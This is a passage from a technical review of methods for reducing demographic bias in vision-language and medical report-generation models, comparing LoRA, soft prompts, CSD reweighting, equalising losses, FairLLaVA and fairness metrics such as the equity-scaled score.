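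They also don't specify which parts of the model had adapters. Developers often attach LoRA only to the language model, and fully fine-tuning LLaVA-7B's language model alone gave a MaxSkew of 0.98, almost the same as LoRA's 0.99. So LoRA may have matched full fine-tuning of the same part, and fallen behind full fine-tuning of both parts only because the image encoder stayed frozen. Applying LoRA to the image encoder as well would test this.

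Cheng and colleagues found the same order of the two methods as Girrbach and colleagues, but they report no benchmark scores for the LoRA model, so their result can't confirm the trade-off.

### Lighter pruning

Pruning may work better in small amounts. When An and colleagues removed 5% of the model instead of 10% or more, its trade-off score was 1.53, where higher is better. The score was 1.54 for DebiasLens at its standard setting, 1.30 for LoRA, 1.29 for full fine-tuning, 1.18 for pruning half the model and 0.92 for the soft prompt.

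The score is hard to interpret because An and colleagues describe it only as proportional to the change in bias minus the change in general performance, so we can't tell from it how much bias 5% pruning removed. It also seems to favour methods that change little. A debiasing instruction scored 1.35, above both kinds of fine-tuning, although in Girrbach and colleagues' experiment it left most of the bias in place.

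Better ways of choosing what to remove might also help. *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, 2025) searches for a combination of attention heads to switch off instead of ranking them one by one. Testing every combination on the full model would take too long, so it uses smaller models to predict each one's effect on bias and general performance. In text-only models, this reduced gender bias by up to 40%. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) defines bias as the difference between a text model's responses to a majority and a minority group, then removes the attention heads or neurons that contribute most to it. Unlike Girrbach and colleagues' loss, this definition compares groups. Multimodal versions of either method could avoid some of the problems in the five-model experiment.

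### Soft prompts and LoRA in text-only models

In text-only models, by contrast, soft prompts had almost no effect. In *PRIDE*, Menke and Hagendorff (2025) tried to reduce bias against LGBTQIA+ people in three models by training on 3.1 million sentences from news articles on queer topics. They used either LoRA at rank 8, which trains about 0.04% of the weights, or a soft prompt of ten vectors.

The test, WinoQueer, uses pairs of negative sentences that differ only in an identity term, such as "gay" or "straight". It compares the probability the model assigns to the rest of the sentence after each term and converts the result to a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 is neutral, and higher scores indicate bias against queer people. The table shows the overall scores for gender identity.

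| Model | Before training | LoRA | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8 | 58.8 | 73.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8 | 44.1 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9 | 21.1 | 75.9 |

LoRA had a large effect on all three models, but the soft prompt changed no score by more than five points. The results for sexual orientation were similar. LoRA lowered Mistral's score from 79.4 to 44.4, while the soft prompt lowered it only to 79.3.

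A large effect isn't always an improvement, though. LoRA moved Gemma from 25 points above neutral to 29 points below it, leaving it further from neutral than before. Scores for some individual terms also moved the wrong way. Llama's score for "transgender" rose from 80.5 to 84.7, and Mistral's score for "enby" (a short form of "non-binary") fell from 95.6 to 13.0. Menke and Hagendorff acknowledge the over-correction in Gemma and note that they used default settings. They didn't test the models' general abilities, so we don't know whether LoRA harmed them.

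They suggest that soft prompts work better in models with more than a billion parameters, but all three of their models are well above that size. The training task is a more plausible reason than model size for the contrast with Girrbach and colleagues. Their loss required only a fixed pattern of "yes" and "no" probabilities, and twenty vectors can easily push a model towards that. Ten vectors have little room for what millions of news sentences contain about dozens of identities. If this is right, soft prompts are best suited to narrow changes in behaviour, which are also the changes most likely to spill over into unrelated yes-or-no questions.

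PRIDE also took a lot of computing time. Each method ran for about 25 hours on four A100 GPUs, more than five times the GPU hours that Cheng and colleagues needed to fine-tune a multimodal model in full, mostly because PRIDE's dataset is large. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) used LoRA at rank 8 on LLaMA-3.1 8B with a much smaller set of sentences built from templates, and each run took about three hours on one 48 GB GPU.

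Two other text-only studies show how much LoRA's effect depends on the training data. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral-7B assigned some emotions more often to one gender than the other when it read captions. Fine-tuning with LoRA removed every statistically detectable difference, while prompting did not. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used LoRA to make LLaMA-3.2-3B better at identifying the gender of members of the European Parliament. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the model became substantially worse at identifying women.

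### Using an adapter only when it is needed

Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA lets a developer switch the correction off by disabling the adapter. This helps because much of the damage on general benchmarks comes from applying the correction to questions that have nothing to do with people. A soft prompt is just as easy to leave out, but restoring a pruned model means loading the original weights.

*Acmite* (2026) automates the switch for text models. It stores vectors b_i for a set of stereotype-related concepts, converts each input x into a vector e(x), and finds the closest match:

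$$s_{\max}(x)=\max_i\cos\big(e(x),b_i\big)$$

If this similarity reaches a chosen threshold, the model uses the adapter; otherwise it runs with its original weights. With a suitable threshold, a question about nurses would activate the adapter and a question about street signs would not.

In a multimodal model, the switch would have to check the image as well as the text, for example to detect whether the image shows a person. The request "Describe this picture" contains nothing related to stereotypes, but the answer may still call a woman in plain clothes a nurse. Checking for people would protect performance on charts, documents and landscapes, but not on ordinary questions about pictures of people, because the adapter would still be active.

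## Which fine-tuning loss reduces stereotypes most?

Counter-stereotype debiasing (CSD) leaves the least bias of the losses that researchers have compared on the same models and images. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, who designed it, CSD beat the plain next-token loss nearly every time without doing more damage to performance on general benchmarks. Girrbach and colleagues compared five models using an equalising loss, which has a different aim and may itself have caused much of the damage they found.

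### How CSD weights each image

Plain fine-tuning on balanced data counts every image equally. CSD multiplies the next-token loss L_i of image i by a weight that depends on its Skew:

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-\text{Skew}_i}\,L_i$$

Skew is a logarithm, so the exponential turns it back into a ratio of shares:

$$e^{-\text{Skew}}=\frac{\text{fair share}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

This is importance weighting, which statisticians use to correct unrepresentative samples. If women are 70% of the people in a survey but half of the population, each woman's answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and each man's gets 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. CSD treats the model's output as the unrepresentative sample. In the earlier example, 56 of the 80 people labelled as nurses (70%) were women, so images of female nurses get a weight of 0.71 and images of male nurses get 1.67. Because the training images were already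 balanced, this weighting deliberately unbalances them against the stereotype.

Plain fine-tuning already updates the model five times as strongly for a male nurse it recognises with probability 0.5 as for a female nurse it recognises with probability 0.9. CSD's weights raise that ratio to about twelve.

Every image has a gender, a race and an age, each with its own Skew. CSD uses only the Skew furthest from zero. Suppose the model outputs "nurse" too often for women (0.34) and too rarely for Black people (−0.30). CSD then gives an image of a Black female nurse a weight of 0.71, even though training on more such images would help reduce the racial bias.

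The weights also have no upper limit. With two equal groups, they can't fall below 0.5, but LLaVA-7B's average MinSkew on CMSC, Cheng and colleagues' dataset, is −1.62, and a group with that Skew gets a weight of 5. A group that never gets the label has an infinite weight.

An error in computing Skew would carry over into training. For LLaVA-13B, Cheng and colleagues report a Skew of 1.6 for old people and "belligerent", but the maximum for two equal age groups is 0.69. If they used the same calculation during training, those images got a weight of 0.20, below the lowest possible value of 0.5.

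### The resampling rule

CSD also changes how often each image appears. Before every pass through the data, it draws a random number between 0 and Skew + τ₁ for each image with a positive Skew, and keeps the image only if the number is larger than its Skew. Cheng and colleagues set τ₁ to 1, so the chance of keeping a female nurse is

$$\frac{\tau_1}{\text{Skew}+\tau_1}=\frac{1}{0.34+1}=0.75$$

CSD keeps every image with a negative Skew and duplicates some of them. For each combination of group and label, it keeps a running total of the absolute values of these Skews. When the total passes a second threshold, also 1, CSD adds another copy of the current image and resets the total to zero. Each image of a male nurse adds 0.51, so the total passes 1 at every second image, and these images appear 1.5 times on average.

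With resampling and weighting combined, an image of a male nurse counts 1.5 × 1.67 = 2.5 times and one of a female nurse 0.75 × 0.71 = 0.53 times, a ratio of about 4.7. The weights alone would give a ratio of 2.3 and resampling alone 2.0, so their effects are about equal here. When the bias is severe, weighting has the larger effect. At a Skew of −1.62, the weight is 5, while resampling can still add at most one extra copy of each image.

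Applying both corrections could in principle reverse the stereotype. For example, a model might have to choose between "nurse" and "doctor" from images that reveal only gender, and give 70% of its "nurse" labels to women and 70% of its "doctor" labels to men. Under fixed weights, the loss is lowest when the model labels a man a nurse with probability 1.67/(1.67 + 0.71) = 0.70, the reverse of the original bias. Adding resampling raises this probability to 0.82.

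Such a reversal is less likely because the learning rates are so low that the model moves only part of the way, and because the weights return to 1 as Skew shrinks, if CSD keeps recomputing Skew. Cheng and colleagues say the weights adjust during training but give no schedule. Each update of the weights requires the model to label all 48,134 training images again, which would take about four GPU hours at the 0.31 seconds per answer measured for InternVL2-8B.

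### What each part adds

Cheng and colleagues trained four models on CMSC, using each part of CSD alone and both together. The table gives MinSkew, then MaxSkew, on FairFace's real photographs.

| Model | Plain loss | Resampling only | Reweighting only | Both (CSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −1.02 / 0.49 | −0.92 / 0.48 | −0.89 / 0.42 | −0.86 / 0.40 |
| LLaVA-13B | −1.31 / 0.41 | −0.82 / 0.38 | −1.05 / 0.39 | −0.71 / 0.38 |
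| Qwen-VL-7B | −1.39 / 0.69 | −0.80 / 0.32 | −0.77 / 0.33 | −0.77 / 0.26 |
| Bunny-8B | −1.00 / 0.42 | −0.99 / 0.31 | −0.94 / 0.28 | −0.90 / 0.26 |

Each part alone improved on the plain loss, and combining them gave the best result in every cell. For LLaVA-7B, however, most of the improvement in MinSkew came from the balanced images. Plain fine-tuning on them achieved 92% of CSD's total improvement, compared with 77% for LLaVA-13B, 56% for Bunny and 28% for Qwen-VL. With CSD, Qwen-VL's most disadvantaged group rose from 25% of its fair rate to 46%, while Bunny's rose from 37% to 41%.

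Neither part of CSD is clearly better. Reweighting alone beat resampling alone in five of the eight comparisons in the table. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) found that resampling works better in practice even when the two are statistically equivalent. The ablation doesn't test that finding, because CSD's two parts correct by different amounts and so aren't equivalent.

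Cheng and colleagues also trained each model on only one group of labels (personality, responsibility or education) and tested it on all three groups and on two other datasets. CSD scored better than the plain loss in 118 of 120 comparisons. Some margins were negligible, such as Bunny's −1.1291 against −1.1297, but others were large. When Qwen-VL was trained on the education labels, its MaxSkew for education was 2.35 with the plain loss and 0.24 with CSD. The 120 comparisons come from only 12 pairs of trained models, and there were no repeated runs.

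CSD also helped more when the training data was narrower. With SocialCounterfactuals, which covers only occupations, it improved LLaVA-13B's MinSkew on FairFace from −1.79 to −0.85 and Qwen-VL's from −1.82 to −0.92, though Bunny's barely changed. One figure for LLaVA-7B is doubtful because its MinSkew with CSD is −0.8622 for both training datasets.

On the general benchmarks VQAv2, MMBench and TextVQA, models trained with CSD on CMSC scored between 0.5 points below and 1.5 points above the original models. Both LLaVA models scored slightly higher with CSD than with the plain loss on all three, but by at most about one point. CSD evidently preserves general ability as well as plain fine-tuning does, but probably no better.

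### A test by another group

*Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced CSD on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both reads and generates images. The table shows the average size of Skew on 2,000 of CMSC's test images.

| Training | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Plain loss, balanced data | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| CSD | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

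CSD again did best, but its lead for gender and race is tiny. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the plain-loss model was also trained on text and on image generation.

The low scores also suggest that both models learned CMSC's labels, which would produce a low Skew even if they learned nothing about fairness. Each of the 18 labels covers only about 110 test images. A model that ignored race when choosing labels would still score about 0.2 for race by chance, because the seven races would rarely be evenly represented among so few images. A score of 0.03 is hard to reach without labelling most images correctly. The Skew for age may have stayed high because some of the education labels are hard to recognise in CMSC's pictures of old people.

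CSD's small lead fits Byrd and Lipton's (2018) finding, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, that importance weights affect a deep network early in training but matter less and less once the network can fit its training data. Lin and colleagues trained for five passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate Cheng and colleagues chose for LLaVA. If this also happens in multimodal models, CSD is most useful in short runs with low learning rates, which also best protect general ability.

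Lin and colleagues found no benefit outside the labelling task. Janus-Pro's written descriptions were as sensitive to gender, race and age as before, and its generated images became slightly less balanced by gender and race.

### The equalising loss

Girrbach and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure", such as whether the person in a photograph is honest. Their loss is

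$$L=|p(\text{yes})-0.5|+|p(\text{no})-0.5|$$

The first term alone wouldn't be enough, because it would put half of the probability on "yes" and let the other half go anywhere. If the loss only required "yes" and "no" to be equally likely, a model could give each a probability of 0.01 and answer with something irrelevant. Girrbach and colleagues chose the target of 0.5 to avoid teaching the model to stop following instructions in this way.

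But the loss reaches zero only when "yes" and "no" each have probability 0.5, which leaves none for "unsure", the best answer to a question about a stranger's honesty. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1 has a loss of 0.8. One that answers "unsure" with probability 0.9 and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 0.9, so the loss penalizes declining to answer slightly more than a confident judgement. Girrbach and colleagues targeted "yes" and "no" because many models gave "unsure" little probability to begin with, but LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, one of the five models they trained, had preferred "unsure" on more than 30% of prompts.

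The trained models didn't always reach this optimum. Girrbach and colleagues show examples from LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B in which all three options ended up with similar probabilities, so "unsure" had become more likely. They suggest this happened because the model answers with a letter and the options appear in random order. If "yes" is sometimes A, sometimes B and sometimes C, making "yes" and "no" equally likely also makes the letters equally likely, whatever they stand for.

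If the model learns to be indecisive between answer letters in general, this would affect every multiple-choice question. The training questions all require judgements that a photograph can't support, and none of them rewards a confident answer. The loss doesn't penalize the model for becoming equally indecisive about which letter describes a chart.

A model can still answer correctly when its probabilities are flatter. If the right letter falls from 0.90 to 0.40 and the three wrong ones have 0.20 each, the model chooses the right one. But the margin is smaller, so a slight preference for the letter A can more easily change the answer. *MMBench* (2023) penalises such changes heavily because its standard scoring repeats each question for every rotation of the options and gives credit only if all the answers are right. With four options and independent errors, a model that is right on 90% of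 attempts would score about 66%, and one that is right on 80% would score about 41%.

### How much of the damage comes from the loss?

The benchmark *MME* (2023) consists entirely of yes-or-no questions, and the equalising loss pushes yes-or-no answers towards an even split. Random guessing scores 75 of the 200 points in each subtask. *MM-LIMA* (2023) gives the number of subtasks as 14, so guessing scores 1,050 points in total. The five original models averaged 1,774, which is 724 points above guessing. Full fine-tuning removed 42% of that margin, and LoRA removed 33%.

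Soft prompts leave the model's weights unchanged, yet they brought the average below chance. This suggests that the damage doesn't depend mainly on how many weights training changes. All three methods used the equalising loss, so it is a likely common cause, although the soft prompts also had a learning rate ten times as high.

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning gives a rough estimate of how much of the damage comes from the loss. LoRA trained far fewer parameters, but the score on MME, which uses yes-or-no questions, still fell 80% as much as it did with full fine-tuning. So up to about four-fifths of that damage may come from what the two methods share (the loss, the questions and the optimiser) rather than from which weights were trained. On MMBench the shared part is only 40%, so training more weights seems to have mattered there.

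Cheng and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaVA-7B with little effect on its MMBench score, which suggests the same thing. Their much lower learning rate may partly explain the small effect, but their loss also rewards the model for confidently choosing the right label.

Girrbach and colleagues list no ordinary questions in their training data and no loss term to protect general ability. Other methods include such a safeguard. For example, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes BiasEdit, a method for text models that pairs its debiasing loss with a second loss for retaining language ability. Training on ordinary multiple-choice questions with right answers alongside the equalising loss would be a simple way to test how much of the damage to general ability is avoidable.

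### Equal shares or no opinion

Under the plain loss and CSD, a model counts as fair when every group gets each label at its fair rate. The model still has to choose a label, and it may call strangers "belligerent" based on a photograph, as long as it does so equally often for men and women, young and old people, and all seven races.

The equalising loss is zero only when the model gives each trait a probability of 0.5 for every face. A model that gave "friendly" a probability of 0.9 for every face would have no gender gap, but its loss would be 0.8. The loss doesn't compare groups, so it needs no labels for gender, race or age. In principle it should reduce racial bias as well as gender bias, though Girrbach and colleagues tested only gender.

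Having no opinion is the better standard for questions that a photograph can't answer. However, giving "yes" and "no" equal probability is a poor way to express this, because a model that samples its answers would call half of all strangers dishonest when asked about their honesty.

Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for answering "can't tell" when a scene is ambiguous. *FairReason* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on 3,000 questions from two bias benchmarks, some with ambiguous scenes and others with enough information to answer. It compared ordinary fine-tuning, imitation of a stronger model's reasoning, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a rule scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO did best, raising scores on the multimodal benchmark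 from 0.35 and 0.38 to 0.54 for both models.

When about a fifth of the training examples concerned bias and the rest reasoning, GRPO reduced stereotype scores by 10% and kept 88% of the original reasoning accuracy. Training only on bias examples improved results on the bias tests by just a few more points and damaged reasoning much more. Pan and colleagues didn't test CSD or the equalising loss.

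### Why the two sets of results can't be ranked

Cheng and colleagues measured which labels models chose, while Girrbach and colleagues measured how probable "yes" was. These two measures can rank models in opposite order. Suppose that after training with the equalising loss, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.501 for every woman and 0.499 for every man, with the rest going to "no". The average gap is 0.002, but if the model always outputs its most likely answer, it will output "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man, which is the largest possible Skew. A model with "yes" probabilities of 0.9 for women and 0.6 for men has a much larger gap of 0.3, but its Skew is zero because it outputs "yes" for everyone.

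The experiments also differ in almost everything else. The CSD experiments trained models on synthetic images and aimed to reduce bias by gender, race and age, while those with the equalising loss used real photographs and tested only for gender bias. The learning rates for full fine-tuning of LLaVA models differed by a factor of 200.

Only one model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, seems to appear in both studies. CSD raised the model's most disadvantaged group from 3% to 49% of the fair rate on FairFace, while full fine-tuning with the equalising loss increased the model's gender bias score. This favours CSD, but steadier answers could account for the rise.

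## Can a model be trained to work equally well for every group?

Current evidence suggests that training can only partly equalise how well a model works for different groups. Several training methods have narrowed accuracy gaps between groups of patients, but sometimes a gap shrank because accuracy fell for the group that had been better off. CSD and the equalising loss don't address such gaps because they target stereotypes.

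### Gaps in medical reports

A report-writing model takes a chest X-ray and writes the findings a radiologist would. These reports rarely mention a patient's gender or race, so searching them for gendered words reveals little. The X-ray itself contains much more information about these traits. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, cite work in which neural networks recognised a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, even though doctors couldn't.

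Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, compared groups in MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection of X-rays and reports. They tested a small report-writing model, R2Gen, and a text model that summarises reports. Texts for women, younger patients and Black patients shared more words with the radiologist's. But when texts were scored on correct diagnoses, those for women, older patients and White patients usually scored higher. Which group is worse off therefore depends partly on the metric.

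Some of the gaps come from the reports themselves. Longer reference reports are harder to match word for word, and patients with more diseases tend to get higher diagnosis scores. When Chen and colleagues duplicated male patients until there were as many men as women, the gap remained.

Group size is also a poor guide to which groups need help. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues found that White patients, the largest group in MIMIC-CXR, didn't get the best reports from any baseline model. Black patients nearly always did, though there were fewer than half as many of them. Giving smaller groups more weight would therefore favour a group that already gets good reports.

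### How FairLLaVA works

FairLLaVA instead tries to remove age, gender and race from the model's internal activations, so that the model can't use them as shortcuts. It combines the language model Vicuna-7B with an image encoder trained on biomedical pictures. Bhosale and colleagues first train only the connector between the two. They then add LoRA adapters to the language model and train them with the connector, keeping the encoder frozen.

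For each patient i, they take the hidden state h_i from the 16th layer of the language model. A small classifier φ tries to read the patient's attribute a_i from it. In a batch of B patients, the classifier's loss is

$$L_{class}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\phi(a_i\mid h_i)$$

The penalty on the language model estimates the mutual information between attribute and hidden state, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

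$$L_{info}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\phi(a_i\mid h_i)-\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j\neq i}\log\phi(a_i\mid h_j)$$

The first term is high when the classifier can predict a patient's group from that patient's hidden state. The second term subtracts how well the same label fits other patients' hidden states. A classifier that always predicts "White" because most patients are White scores the same on both terms, so the penalty is zero.

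The full loss adds the ordinary next-token loss L_LM:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{class}+\lambda_2L_{info}+\lambda_3L_{LM}$$

Each batch has two updates. The first trains the classifier without changing the language model. The second freezes the classifier and trains the adapters and connector to lower L_info and L_LM. Each attribute has its own classifier, and on MIMIC-CXR the classifiers add only about 57,000 parameters. Training took about 17 hours on eight A6000 GPUs for MIMIC-CXR's 400,000 images, and 4 hours for the 87,000 images of PadChest, a Spanish collection.

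### When the estimate is a true upper bound

*CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the penalty and proved that the estimate is never lower than the true mutual information if φ gives the exact probability of each attribute. Suppose half the patients are women, and the classifier always gives one gender a probability of 0.9 and is right nine times in ten. The estimate is then 0.88, while the true value is 0.37. Lowering such an estimate far enough also lowers the true value.

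A trained classifier is only approximate, so the guarantee needs a condition. Write p for the true distribution and q(a,h) = φ(a|h)p(h) for the one the classifier implies. The estimate is an upper bound if

$$KL\big(p(a,h)\,\|\,q(a,h)\big)\le KL\big(p(a)p(h)\,\|\,q(a,h)\big)$$

where KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. In other words, q must be at least as close to the truth as to a world in which attributes and hidden states are unrelated. If the condition fails, the estimate can be too low, but by less than ε as long as the classifier's own KL distance from the true probabilities is at most ε.

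A weak classifier can therefore make the penalty useless. If it gives both genders a probability of 0.5 for every patient, the estimated mutual information is zero even when the hidden states reveal gender perfectly. A confidently wrong classifier gives a negative estimate, although true mutual information can't be negative. If the classifier were fixed, training could lower the penalty by making women's hidden states look like men's and vice versa, which would remove no information about gender. Retraining the classifier on every batch is meant to prevent this.

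To test the value of retraining the classifier, Bhosale and colleagues removed age information with one they had trained beforehand and frozen. The overall BLEU-4 score, which measures matching four-word phrases, was 10.5, compared with 14.0 when the classifier and the model trained together. They think a strong frozen classifier removes clinically useful features along with age information.

FairLLaVA does not report whether a new classifier could still infer age, gender or race from the finished model, so the evidence for the method rests on the reports the model generates.

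### Results on chest X-rays

The table shows the gaps between the best- and worst-served groups on MIMIC-CXR, in points out of 100. The first number in each cell is the gap in RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings and body parts mentioned in the two reports. The second is the gap in GREEN, which uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors. LLaVA-Rad is an existing report-writing model without a fairness method.

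| Model | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 6.2 / 8.0 | 20.0 / 16.9 | 2.2 / 2.3 | 29.8 / 35.8 |
| Reweighting by group size | 5.3 / 5.5 | 8.6 / 14.9 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 20.8 / 24.4 |
| Resampling by group size | 7.7 / 15.3 | 7.5 / 16.1 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 25.6 / 34.6 |
| Adversarial classifier | 3.5 / 3.0 | 1.6 / 11.3 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 10.6 / 9.4 |
| FairLLaVA | 3.5 / 10.0 | 5.6 / 12.3 | 0.5 / 1.8 | 28.5 / 34.3 |

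FairLLaVA narrowed five of these six gaps relative to LLaVA-Rad and lost little overall quality. The adversarial classifier, which Bhosale and colleagues trained before debiasing, left small gaps but ruined the reports. Reweighting also greatly reduced quality.

The gender result shows that a gap can narrow without any group doing better. If men and women count equally in the overall score, LLaVA-Rad's RadGraph scores were 30.9 for the better-served gender and 28.7 for the other. FairLLaVA's were 28.8 and 28.3, about 2 points and 0.4 points lower. For age, these figures don't show whether reports improved for the worst-served group or only got worse for the best-served one.

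Removing one attribute at a time often worsened the results for others. Bhosale and colleagues checked this by comparing patients who differed in only one attribute, such as patients of the same race and gender but different age groups. Removing age alone cut the RadGraph age gap from 10.4 to 8.2, but raised the race gap from 3.6 to 4.1 and the gender gap from 1.2 to 1.6. Removing all three together narrowed every gap, which is some of the best evidence for the method.

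The choice of layer also mattered. The table shows the RadGraph results when the classifier reads different layers.

| Layer | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.4 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 29.7 |
| Middle (16th) | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 28.5 |
| Last | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 29.7 |
| Average of all three | 4.5 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 29.9 |

The middle layer gave the smallest gaps for race and gender, and for all three attributes on BLEU-4. It also had the lowest overall RadGraph score.

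On PadChest, the improvement over LLaVA-Rad was consistent but tiny. The overall score rose from 39.8 to 40.0, and the GREEN gap between age groups fell from 31.5 to 30.5 points, which is still far from equal performance.

Small groups make all these gaps uncertain. The MIMIC-CXR test data that Bhosale and colleagues used to count diseases included 51 Hispanic patients, 77 Asian patients and 87 patients under 45. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across reports, the average for 51 patients has a standard error of 3.5 points. As with MaxSkew, comparing only the best- and worst-scoring groups would also show some gap even for a perfectly fair model.

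When groups are small, a real gap between them can also fail to reach statistical significance. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), UniRG-CXR's reports scored 1.13 on average for White women and 0.92 for non-White women, a difference that could matter to patients. The paper still presents the model as equitable because none of 12 comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

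### The equity-scaled score

Bhosale and colleagues rank models mainly by an equity-scaled score, which combines the overall score M and the gap Δ:

$$ES=\frac{M}{1+\Delta}$$

The purpose is sensible, because a model that is equally bad for everyone has no gap between groups. On MIMIC-CXR, FairLLaVA had the best equity-scaled score of 11 models in 7 of 12 combinations of metric and attribute. LLaVA-Rad beat it on both BLEU-based gender scores, and FairLLaVA never came first on GREEN. FairLLaVA was best in 5 of 8 combinations on PadChest and 5 of 6 on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs.

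However, the ranking depends on the units. Compare a model that scores 30% with a 5-point gap and one that scores 20% with a 1-point gap:

| Units | 30% overall, 5-point gap | 20% overall, 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 30/(1 + 5) = 5 | 20/(1 + 1) = 10 |
| Fractions | 0.30/(1 + 0.05) = 0.286 | 0.20/(1 + 0.01) = 0.198 |

The second model has a higher score than the first when the calculation uses percentages, but a lower one when it uses fractions. A 1-point gap halves the score in percentages but lowers it by only 1% in fractions, so the units determine how much loss of quality a smaller gap can offset. In this example, using percentages ranks the second model higher even though it is worse for every group. Its best group scores at most 21%, while the first model's worst group scores at least 25%.

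This happens with real models too. When groups are defined by race, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B has an equity-scaled GREEN score of 5.59, ahead of FairLLaVA's 3.11. But its overall GREEN score is 16.1 with a gap of 1.9, so no racial group can average more than 18.0, while FairLLaVA's worst-served group gets at least 24.3. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that such wins on GREEN are an artefact of poor overall performance.

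The same problem affects FairLLaVA's lead. Bhosale and colleagues' main tables use percentages, where FairLLaVA beats LLaVA-Rad in nine of the 12 comparisons on MIMIC-CXR. If we recompute the scores in fractions from the published gaps and overall scores, FairLLaVA wins only one of them, RadGraph across age groups. On PadChest it stays ahead in either unit because its overall scores are higher and its gaps are smaller. For HAM10000, they give only equity-scaled scores. FairLLaVA's score for accuracy across age groups is 2.63, so an overall accuracy of 80% would imply a gap of 29 points.

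They also seem to have switched units in one comparison. On CheXpert-F1, which checks for common diseases, FairLLaVA scored about 69 and Chen and colleagues' method about 24. If the gap between groups is measured in percentages, a score of 69 requires almost no gap. If it is measured in fractions, the score allows a gap of a point or two. Either way, most of the difference between the two scores must come from overall accuracy, so the comparison is weak evidence about fairness.

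Other studies use the same name for different formulas. *FairMedFM* (2024) replaces the gap with the standard deviation across groups, and *Fair Distillation* (2024) uses the average distance from the overall score. *FairSeg* (2023) warns that the standard-deviation version may barely differ from the overall score, a weakness that comes from using fractions.

One alternative, in *FairREAD* (2024), doesn't depend on units. It subtracts the relative change in the gap from the relative change in performance, both measured against a baseline model. But it exaggerates small changes when the baseline gap is small. FairLLaVA's gender gap on BLEU-4 is 0.45 points and LLaVA-Rad's is 0.23, a trivial difference that would count as a near doubling of unfairness. Publishing every group's score avoids these problems.

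### Giving neglected groups more influence

Other methods change how much each patient counts in training rather than altering the hidden states. Chen and colleagues train only on the hardest cases in each batch, judged by the next-token loss and by how well the model ranks good reports above bad ones. Their method needs no group labels and reduced gaps between groups by 35% on average, while overall accuracy usually changed by less than 2%.

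Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, adapted GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that *FairReason* used against stereotypes. For a group with N examples and an average reward r̄, they divide the training signal by

$$T=\sqrt{N}\,\bar r$$

Small groups and groups that the model often gets wrong therefore have more influence. If one group is 100 times as large as another and their rewards are equal, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from 1% to 9%.

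Dai and colleagues trained two medical models on seven sets of scans and photographs, and averaged the results over four runs. In QoQ-Med3-8B, the largest gap between patient groups in F1, a score lowered by both missed and false diagnoses, fell from 0.092 with ordinary GRPO to 0.053 with the new method. Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.7%. In MedGemma-4B, the gap fell only from 0.080 to 0.072, but F1 improved in 25 of 33 patient groups, so the method didn't work mainly by worsening results for the groups that already had better ones.

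One fairness measure got worse in QoQ-Med3. The gap in predictive parity, which is based on how often a positive diagnosis is correct, rose from 16.6 to 22.7. Dai and colleagues also tried a version that uses no demographic labels and instead groups patients by clustering them on the model's rewards. It raised MedGemma's F1 by 12% but widened the gap by a third.

Penalising the gap directly is another option. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, used LoRA on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Write p̄_s for the average probability that the model gives the correct diagnosis in group s. One of their losses is

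$$L=L_{CE}+\lambda\big(\max_s\bar p_s-\min_s\bar p_s\big)$$

where L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The extra term pushes the worst group's probability up and the best group's down, so the model can lower it by getting worse at diagnosing the best-served patients.

Gu and colleagues got their best result by giving smaller ethnic groups more weight instead. This reduced the accuracy gap from 3.8 to 1.2 points, but overall accuracy was only 53% on a yes-or-no question, which is close to what guessing would achieve. Only about 86 of the 2,000 test patients were Hispanic, so one more correct diagnosis would raise that group's accuracy by 1.2 points.

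### When a patient's group is clinically useful

Removing demographic information makes sense if it is only a shortcut. Bhosale and colleagues point out that the equipment and the angle of an X-ray can correlate with a patient's demographic group. A model that learns to associate a certain machine with healthy patients might overlook disease in the group that machine usually scans.

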